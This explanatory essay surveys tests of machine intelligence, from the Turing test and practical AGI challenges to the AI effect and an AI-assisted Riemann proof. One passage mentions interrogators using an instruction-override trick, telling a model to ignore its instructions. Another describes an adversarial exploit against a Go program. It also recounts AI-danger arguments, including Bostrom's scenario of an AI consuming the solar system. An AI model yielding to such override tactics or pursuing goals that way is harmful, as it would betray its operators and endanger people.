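Few AI researchers agreed. The organisers had used the number from Turing's forecast as if it were his criterion. The programmers had also presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in his second language, so judges could attribute ignorant or garbled answers to his age or his English. People who chatted with a version of the program online found that it dodged simple questions and changed the subject. Thirty judges are also too few to measure precisely how often the program fooled people. If each judgement was independent, the result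 is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 51%.

Still, the contest did meet the literal terms of the first forecast, fourteen years late. The result is better evidence that the 30% figure is a poor threshold for intelligence than that the chatbot was intelligent.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, announced the first convincing pass of the Turing test in March 2025 and published it in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Their interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time and then chose the human. Many earlier experiments had used only one conversation partner. In "Human or Not?", an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and recognised the bots 60% of the time. With only one partner, it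 is hard to tell whether a machine was convincing or the player trusts everybody to be human. The three-party test requires the interrogator to reject one of the two partners.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the two conversations side by side, had up to five minutes, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machines' replies so that they did not arrive suspiciously fast. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

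Before each conversation, the researchers gave the language model one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules given to human players, recent news and some local knowledge, such as the students' current course offerings. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The controls were two weaker systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o with the plain prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. Interrogators' failure to spot a newer system would have meant little if they had also failed to spot ELIZA.

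The figures below are win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A rate of 50% means interrogators could not tell the difference.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
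| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When the models used the persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, and they picked Meta's Llama about as often. Interrogators in both groups could detect ELIZA, so they were not just guessing.

The table also shows that 30% is a poor threshold. Both newer models exceeded it overall with the plain prompt, even though the undergraduates could tell them from people, and ELIZA came within three percentage points of it on Prolific. Turing's actual criterion is harder to apply, because Jones and Bergen did not measure how often interrogators are wrong when the game is played between a man and a woman. But to match GPT-4.5, the man would have to fool interrogators almost three times out of four, which seems unlikely.

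The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts, since every program needs instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, but the result is weaker evidence of intelligence, because people had worked out what would seem human and the model only had to perform it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. But nobody asked the human witnesses to adopt the model's persona, a shy, slangy teenager, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model with the same instructions.

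Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. They most often based their choices on the style of the writing. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or used a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. A witness's lack of knowledge was a good sign that it was human, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The interrogators were comparing each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does, and its results could change as people's ideas change, even if the machine stays the same.

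Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute games. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages as the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it and won 59% of its games, while Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with the extra ten minutes, people could not reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from a human. GPT-5's rate was well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with the same sort of participants, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

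### Reactions and harder versions

Researchers mostly accepted that machines had passed but denied that this revealed much about intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) attributes this change of attitude to the spread of fluent, appropriate text, which the test had relied on as a rare sign of thought. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The four academics who wrote in *Nature* gave the pass more credit, but ranked Turing-test performance as the lowest of three tiers of evidence, below expert problem solving and revolutionary discoveries. So even people who think AGI has arrived don't rest their case on the Turing test. The experiment also did not resolve the older dispute over whether any kind of behaviour could be enough to show intelligence.

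Some researchers responded by making the game harder. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could imitate a particular person to people who know that person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and recruited 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues for conversations of up to ten minutes. When the system competed with the real researcher, interrogators picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend imitating the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, though with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown up. The rules limited players to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and banned questions like what the interrogator had given the other player for a birthday. This kept the game from being trivial, but it also removed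 an obvious way for friends to check who they were talking to.

Group conversations have given more mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous three-minute chats in groups of four, then asked everyone, including the models, to name the humans. People and models both made mistakes, and some models passed as human, but signs of the real humans were still detectable. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read online discussions written either by humans or by a model identified the human ones 61% of the time, and did not do significantly better with longer discussions. Because they were only reading, they could not ask anyone difficult questions.

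Chatbots have also done poorly as judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The largest recent project, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), ran 72,191 short tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges. The tests went beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours, and they showed that the gap between AI and people had narrowed but not closed.

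None of these experiments gave skilled, well-paid interrogators several hours to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen list longer games, expert interrogators, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback as future work. It is unclear whether a machine that passes a 15-minute test with members of the public would also pass under those conditions.

### Tests of practical ability

Other proposals require the machine to do something useful instead of deceiving people. The broadest is Nilsson's 2005 employment test, which covers all the jobs that people do. Nobody appears to have run it as a series of trials across the economy, and benchmarks made of tasks from many occupations are only a substitute.

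Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed a much smaller test. A robot would enter an ordinary American home it had never seen, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and make a cup of coffee. Most adults can do this without thinking of it as an intellectual achievement, but it is hard for a robot because every kitchen is arranged differently and no one has told it where anything is. Engineers have shown robots making coffee with machines the robots had trained on, but that doesn't test whether they can do it in an unfamiliar kitchen. No one seems to have run a formal trial in randomly chosen homes.

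Ben Goertzel's robot student test, from 2012, requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Language models can already answer many exam questions at degree level or above. But a degree also involves remembering earlier courses over several years, working with other students and finishing long projects, and Goertzel meant a robot that would attend classes. No robot is known to have completed a degree. Universities do not normally admit robots, so a machine could be able to pass the test long before it was allowed to take it.

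In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and instructing it to turn the money into $1 million within a few months on an online retail platform. To pass, it would have to research products, deal with manufacturers, write advertisements and handle customers, with little human help. There is no published attempt with these sums and rules. The nearest evidence comes from a small physical shop in San Francisco. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the AI running the shop fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. This failure is related but does not count as a failed run of Suleyman's test, which involves an online business.

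A system could also meet Suleyman's condition by luck. A gambler who stakes $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one has a 10% chance of ending up with $1 million. Restricting the system to retail rules out casinos, but not similar gambles such as spending everything on one fashionable product. If a hundred companies each let an agent try this, several might announce a pass. A sensible version of the test would require repeated successes, or at least a count of the failures.

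### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The most detailed of the practical tests is a wager. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published their terms in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, given here in shortened form:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives.
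2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*, with nothing invented.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.
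7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

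The bet is harder than it looks because the AI must complete eight of the ten tasks. A system that did everything except write a great book or screenplay and make a great discovery would complete only seven and lose. The AI must therefore do at least one thing that only a few people in the world can do. That is a strange requirement if AGI means having abilities like an ordinary person's, and someone who uses that definition could reasonably say that AGI had arrived even if Brundage loses.

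In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but AI has changed too much since then for that forecast to be very useful. Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Marcus has a stake in the bet, and the judges have not ruled.

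His assessment of the tenth task now looks too harsh. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the proof, the kind of work the tenth task describes. This isn't a complete pass, because a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges might also have to decide whether the solution itself satisfies the ninth task, which would be awkward because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

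### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a successor to the Turing test at the start of 2026. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that companies claim to be near AGI by setting a low standard for it, and that the Turing test rewards the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

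In Ng's version, the AI gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software, as a remote worker would. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the AI might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with ongoing feedback. A skilled human can take the same test, and the AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

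Ng's test has two advantages over a benchmark. Developers can't tune a system to tasks that nobody has written yet, and the training period shows whether the system can learn a new job, not only do one it already knows. But Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a few days of call-centre work are a small sample of those tasks. A system might pass when one judge chooses call-centre work and fail when another chooses bookkeeping. To support a claim about generality, many judges would have to run many trials, which would again raise the question of how many a system must pass. No results from such a competition appear to have been published.

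### Where the tests stood in late 2026

| Test | Year | Pass condition | Status and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing's imitation game | 1950 | The interrogator is wrong as often as when a man and a woman play | Passed in the standard modern version: Jones and Bergen found a 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 with a persona. They did not run man–woman games for comparison |
| Turing's forecast about the game | 1950 | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, by about 2000 | Met, but late: arguably in 2014, and clearly in Jones and Bergen's experiment |
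| Turing's forecast about speech | 1950 | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, by about 2000 | Not met: the claim is still controversial |
| Nilsson's employment test | 2005 | Machines do human jobs acceptably. Nilsson set no required fraction | **Never run** as proposed |
| Wozniak's coffee test | By 2010 | A robot makes coffee in a home it has never seen | **Never run** formally, as far as is known |
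| Goertzel's robot student test | 2012 | A robot enrols at a university and earns a degree | **Never run**, as far as is known |
| Suleyman's money-making test | 2023 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million online in a few months | **Never run** with these terms, as far as is known. Huxiu reports losses at an AI-run shop |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | 2024 | AI can do eight of ten by the end of 2027 | Undecided. Marcus counted none in September 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes work |
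| Ng's Turing-AGI test | 2026 | An AI does several days of unseen work as well as a skilled human | **Never run**, as far as is known |

### Why a pass is hard to settle

The short descriptions of these tests leave out most of what a referee would need. Wozniak's test, for instance, has no time limit and no rules on whether the robot may practise in other kitchens first or call a remote operator when it gets stuck. Some people would pass a robot that took four hours, had practised in ten thousand kitchens or needed an operator's help, and others would fail it on any of these grounds. The test also doesn't compare the robot with people, and some intelligent adults couldn't work an unfamiliar espresso machine.

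Whether a machine passes also depends on how often it must succeed. If making coffee takes six steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete all six in only about 53% of homes (0.9⁶). A company could film a success and a critic a failure on the same day. Success rates fall further on longer work. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The system could therefore do a day's work in Ng's test by the first standard but not by the second. An employer who wanted 99% would presumably get much less than 70 minutes.

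The choice of judges can reverse a verdict even when the rules are clear. Llama won slightly under half of its games when undergraduates were the judges and nearly two-thirds when Prolific participants were, although the machine, the time limit and the type of prompt were the same. On the Prolific results alone, Llama would have been judged more convincing than a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common and could ask each other about campus life.

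Marcus and Brundage dealt with some of these problems in advance. One program need not do all ten tasks, but ten completely separate programs would not count. The resources used must be modest, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. One limit in the mathematics task is still listed as "TBA". They left the rest to a panel of judges with broad discretion, who will also rule on what was technically feasible by the end of 2027, whether or not anyone had tried it. The judges may take months to decide, so their ruling on what AI could do by the end of 2027 may well come in 2028.

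## Did people change the standard after chess, Go and mathematics?

A common complaint in AI is that people lose faith in every test of machine intelligence as soon as a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that chess was a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won, then "suddenly became less important", and that people have raised the bar after every success since. If so, they may never recognise AGI when it arrives, because they will keep raising the standard. Checking this claim requires comparing what particular people said before and after each event.

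### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Its best-known statement is Tesler's Theorem, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with around 1970. Most people quote it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's wording in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler later wrote in his CV that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about intelligence itself rather than which research counts as AI and, taken literally, would rule out AGI until machines had done everything.

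Pamela McCorduck made a more modest claim in *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI also published in 1979. She wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". She did not say that these critics had previously agreed that doing these things would count as thinking.

Suppose 30 of 100 researchers consider chess a good test of intelligence and 70 do not. Before a computer wins, the 30 write most of the articles about computer chess because the others aren't very interested. Afterwards, reporters ask the 70 why the victory doesn't count. Newspaper readers would conclude that researchers had changed their minds, although none had.

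People changed the standard if they said beforehand that an achievement would be enough to show intelligence, then denied it once a machine had managed it. A critic who never accepted the test has not reversed anything. Someone can also be wrong about methods and predict that only an intelligent machine could do a task. If an obviously unintelligent machine then does it, the prediction was false, but that person does not have to call the machine intelligent.

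### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, anticipated the dispute in a 1950 paper on chess programming. He wrote that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were more hopeful, writing in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

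Hofstadter made the most specific prediction, in the same book that made Tesler's Theorem famous. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. The programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Hofstadter labelled this as speculation. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may have distorted his memory.

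Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, although Kasparov won that match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3½–2½. It could only play chess, and it did so by examining about 200 million positions per second and scoring them by rules that its programmers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

Hofstadter's reaction came after Deep Blue won a single game in 1996, more than a year before it won a match. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, a Washington state newspaper. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

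His prediction had been wrong about methods, and giving it up was the only sensible response, since nobody thought Deep Blue was a general intelligence. But he could have said that Deep Blue was thinking, though only about chess. Instead he openly reversed his view of chess and concluded that it had never required thought, which is the restriction that Shannon had described.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he too had been wrong, having told his students only a year earlier that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. He and Hofstadter knew roughly the same facts about the machine but disagreed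 about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to a way of getting it.

Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue fell as well. In Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE*, he described a pawn sacrifice it made in 1996 as his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". By 2010 he was writing that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. This looks like the AI effect, although Kasparov had not said in advance what would count as intelligence, and he had since learned much more about how the program chose its moves.

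Other people never thought chess could settle the matter. Another person quoted in the Spokesman-Review article held that human intelligence required consciousness, and implied that the computer had none. At the other extreme, an essay in Time called Kasparov's one defeat in 1996 "species-defining". Simon, the only one of the three 1958 authors still alive in 1997, had been saying for decades that computers could think, and Deep Blue's win gave him no reason to change his view.

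Hofstadter was still dismissive in 2013. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, complaining that the program revealed nothing about how people play. This standard was not new, because he had wanted AI to explain the human mind since he entered the field. But ten years later, in Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said that a run of successes had started to collapse his core beliefs, and he named Deep Blue's victory as an early one.

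### Go

Attention moved to the board game Go within three months of Deep Blue's victory. In July 1997 the science journalist George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that a computer's defeat of a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, told Johnson that this might take a hundred years. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting pieces is a poor guide to who is ahead. Deep Blue's method was therefore unsuited to Go, and many players believed that the game depended on intuition.

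DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016, nineteen years after the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. DeepMind had trained neural networks on human games to suggest promising moves, improved them by having the program play against itself, and combined them with a search through possible continuations.

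Lee had expected to win easily. He had assumed that AlphaGo was merely a machine for calculating probabilities, but he changed his mind when he saw its 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo's own network had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Lee said that the program was surely creative. He came to think more of the machine, whereas the AI effect predicts that he would have thought less of Go or of creativity after losing.

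The best-known dissent came from Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook. Before the match was over, he wrote that researchers still did not know how to build unsupervised learning, which he considered the largest part of intelligence. Unsupervised learning means learning how the world works by observing it, without being given answers or rewards. LeCun had never proposed Go as a test, and his emphasis on unsupervised learning predated the match, so it was not a new requirement invented to belittle AlphaGo. In May 2015, ten months earlier, he, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had written in *Nature* that they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important.

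Later events gave both sides new evidence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, which weakened the complaint that such methods suited only one game. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, which a decent human player would have noticed. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to search for one. Pelrine's wins suggest that a machine can beat every champion at Go and still lack some of what human players understand about the game.

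Johnson's sentence comes closest, in this case, to a standard that was set and later dropped. But he had called a victory only "a sign" of progress, and AlphaGo's admirers said much the same in 2016.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a replacement for the Turing test and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a person knows at once that "it" refers to the trophy, and that if "big" became "small", "it" would refer to the suitcase. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example.

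Grammar doesn't help with these questions, so a machine would apparently need to know something about trophies, suitcases and fitting. Levesque and colleagues also tried to choose questions that a program could not easily answer from statistics about which words occur together. They considered claiming that anything that passed would almost certainly be thinking in the full human sense, but settled for the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

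In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right, and the $25,000 prize required 90%. By 2019, language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on thousands of similar questions had exceeded 90%. Davis and Morgenstern, with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus, later published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that machines had beaten the challenge and said that common sense remained unsolved.

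Two of the test's three designers therefore abandoned it after machines passed. This is closer to moving the goalposts than anything LeCun did, but they announced the change in the paper's title and kept their original criterion, common sense. They stopped believing that the test's sentences could detect it. That belief had depended on a forecast that statistical methods would fail, and the forecast turned out to be false.

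One could argue that the models had acquired common sense from all that text, and that the designers had been wrong to assume this was impossible, but this argument requires evidence that the models were not using some shortcut. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models that had not been trained on similar questions, and gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Popular language models did no better than chance. This is good evidence for the designers' doubts about the models of 2019, but it doesn't show that the far stronger models of 2026 lack common sense.

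### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version using a model in which each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n always differs from the model's prediction by at most about √n, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. For example, the model predicts about 78,628 primes up to one million, and there are actually 78,498, a difference of 130, while √n is 1,000.

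On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the result. These checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Because the community had written down its standard in advance, the recognition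 lag for the theorem's truth was about a day.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the proof meant far more than that. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full a post in which he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Because the problem was chosen beforehand, nobody could suggest that AI had just picked one that happened to be easy for machines, as one could with the famous problems it solved earlier. Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon reach that level.

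Written evidence shows that some people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a threshold for AI. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky treated proving it as a dangerous threshold. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". Other supposed examples are weaker. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the problem's symbolic importance to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing material in order to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom was warning about giving a powerful AI a careless goal, and his scenario does not imply that any AI that proved the hypothesis would be dangerous.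 Häggström had also planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but found on rereading it that it was about a different problem, which suggests that people can misremember predictions as well as forget them.

Three replies to Yudkowsky accept that the proof is correct. One is that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, answers that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. Williams suggests that mathematical ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Snider agrees with Yudkowsky that AI research will probably speed up, but thinks it's lucky that AI can do superhuman research before it can act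 with broad independence in the real world, because such an AI might help make later systems safe.

Yudkowsky's inference is strongest where testing is as quick and reliable as it is in Lean. Some AI research can be tested that way, such as making a program run faster. No program checks whether a wedding is good, so the proof is only weak evidence about wedding planning. Yudkowsky was also describing a sign of danger, not a criterion for AGI, so somebody could agree with him about the danger and still deny that Claude is generally intelligent.

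The people known to have named the problem did not play down its importance after it was solved. Yudkowsky treated the proof as the warning he had described. According to Torres, Sutherland compiled the code himself and called the result "an historic moment". Most of the errors were in forecasts. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was that the problem would be solved in 2035. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each) would be solved by the end of the year. In 2024, Marcus had scolded an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

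People were less clearly wrong about the method. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he suggested 2050 as a date. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and likens Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute force. But his map of the proof gives some support to Tao's other possibility, a new connection between areas. Zador compared five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by humans. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields of mathematics (12 of 35) and had the most links between fields (29% of all links). These numbers are rough, because Zador made the map automatically and warns that he is not a mathematician.

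The description "brute force" also omits Alpöge's contribution. By his own account, he set out to combine two different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Tao had told Patel that he could imagine smart humans with extremely powerful AI tools solving such a problem, which is roughly what happened, 24 years ahead of his date.

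### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

The strongest objection to the proof came from two philosophers, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Alpöge's 17 million lines do not yet meet those requirements. Buzzard, who works on computer-checked mathematics, made a similar point, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026): "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

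The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) set out this requirement in *After Math* ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, so they did not invent it in response to him. They distinguish a logical proof, whose steps a machine can check without understanding them, from an intelligible one, whose ideas experts can grasp, teach and use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write an enormously complicated valid proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede are just as critical of inspiring arguments that don't establish their conclusions, and they require a real solution to be both logical and intelligible.

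The idea that a proof should bring understanding is older than that essay, which appeared four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. A suspicious reader might say that the essay changed the standard in September instead of November, but it cites a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston on understanding as the purpose of proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's own explanation that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) likewise treats understanding as the main value of mathematics and answers as useful by-products. Interviewers had also anticipated the difficulty. Patel asked Tao in March what would happen if a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis taught people almost nothing, and *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?* (Wicho, 2026) describes a video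 in which mathematicians answered a similar question before any such proof existed.

The history of mathematics gives less support to the stricter claim that an unintelligible proof is not a proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that four colours are enough for any map. Tao notes that nobody has found a conceptually elegant proof since, yet mathematicians have called it the four colour theorem for decades. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that people understood the strategy and left only the long list of cases to the computer. But Alpöge has also described his strategy, as a descendant of an earlier argument for a simpler version of the problem. The two proofs differ in how much people have left to the machine, and that difference is shrinking. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has posted a 265-page draft guide, which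 still relies on thirteen unproved statements, and a check of a shortened proof from 25 November. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the written version of the original proof was a joke, that the real length is about 60,000, and that he expects most of it to prove unnecessary.

If mathematicians do not understand the argument until 2028, then by De Toffoli and Duede's standard the Riemann hypothesis would go from unproved to proved that year, even if the machine had done nothing since 2026. That may be a reasonable way to date progress in mathematics, which is a human activity with human purposes, but it is a poor way to date a machine's ability, because the date depends on how quickly people understand the proof. Their objection would be more useful as a test of whether an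 AI can explain its own proof to experts, which is also an ability. In November 2026, neither Alpöge nor Claude had produced an explanation that mathematicians could follow.

Tao came closer than either philosopher to describing a change of standards. He told Patel that within a decade AI could do much of what fills mathematicians' papers today, and he predicted a version of the AI effect, in which mathematicians would then find that other parts of their work had mattered more. In a lecture that summer, quoted by McBurnett, he said that mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs, and especially on being first, and more on digesting them. This advice implies that the profession had been rewarding people for being first. Tao was openly proposing, before the largest results arrived, that mathematicians change what they value.

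### How often did anyone reverse a standard?

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is the only clear personal reversal in these four cases, and he announced it himself. Davis and Morgenstern dropped a test but kept the criterion behind it. LeCun, De Toffoli and Duede applied standards they had already published, so it would be unfair to accuse them of changing the standard after the fact.

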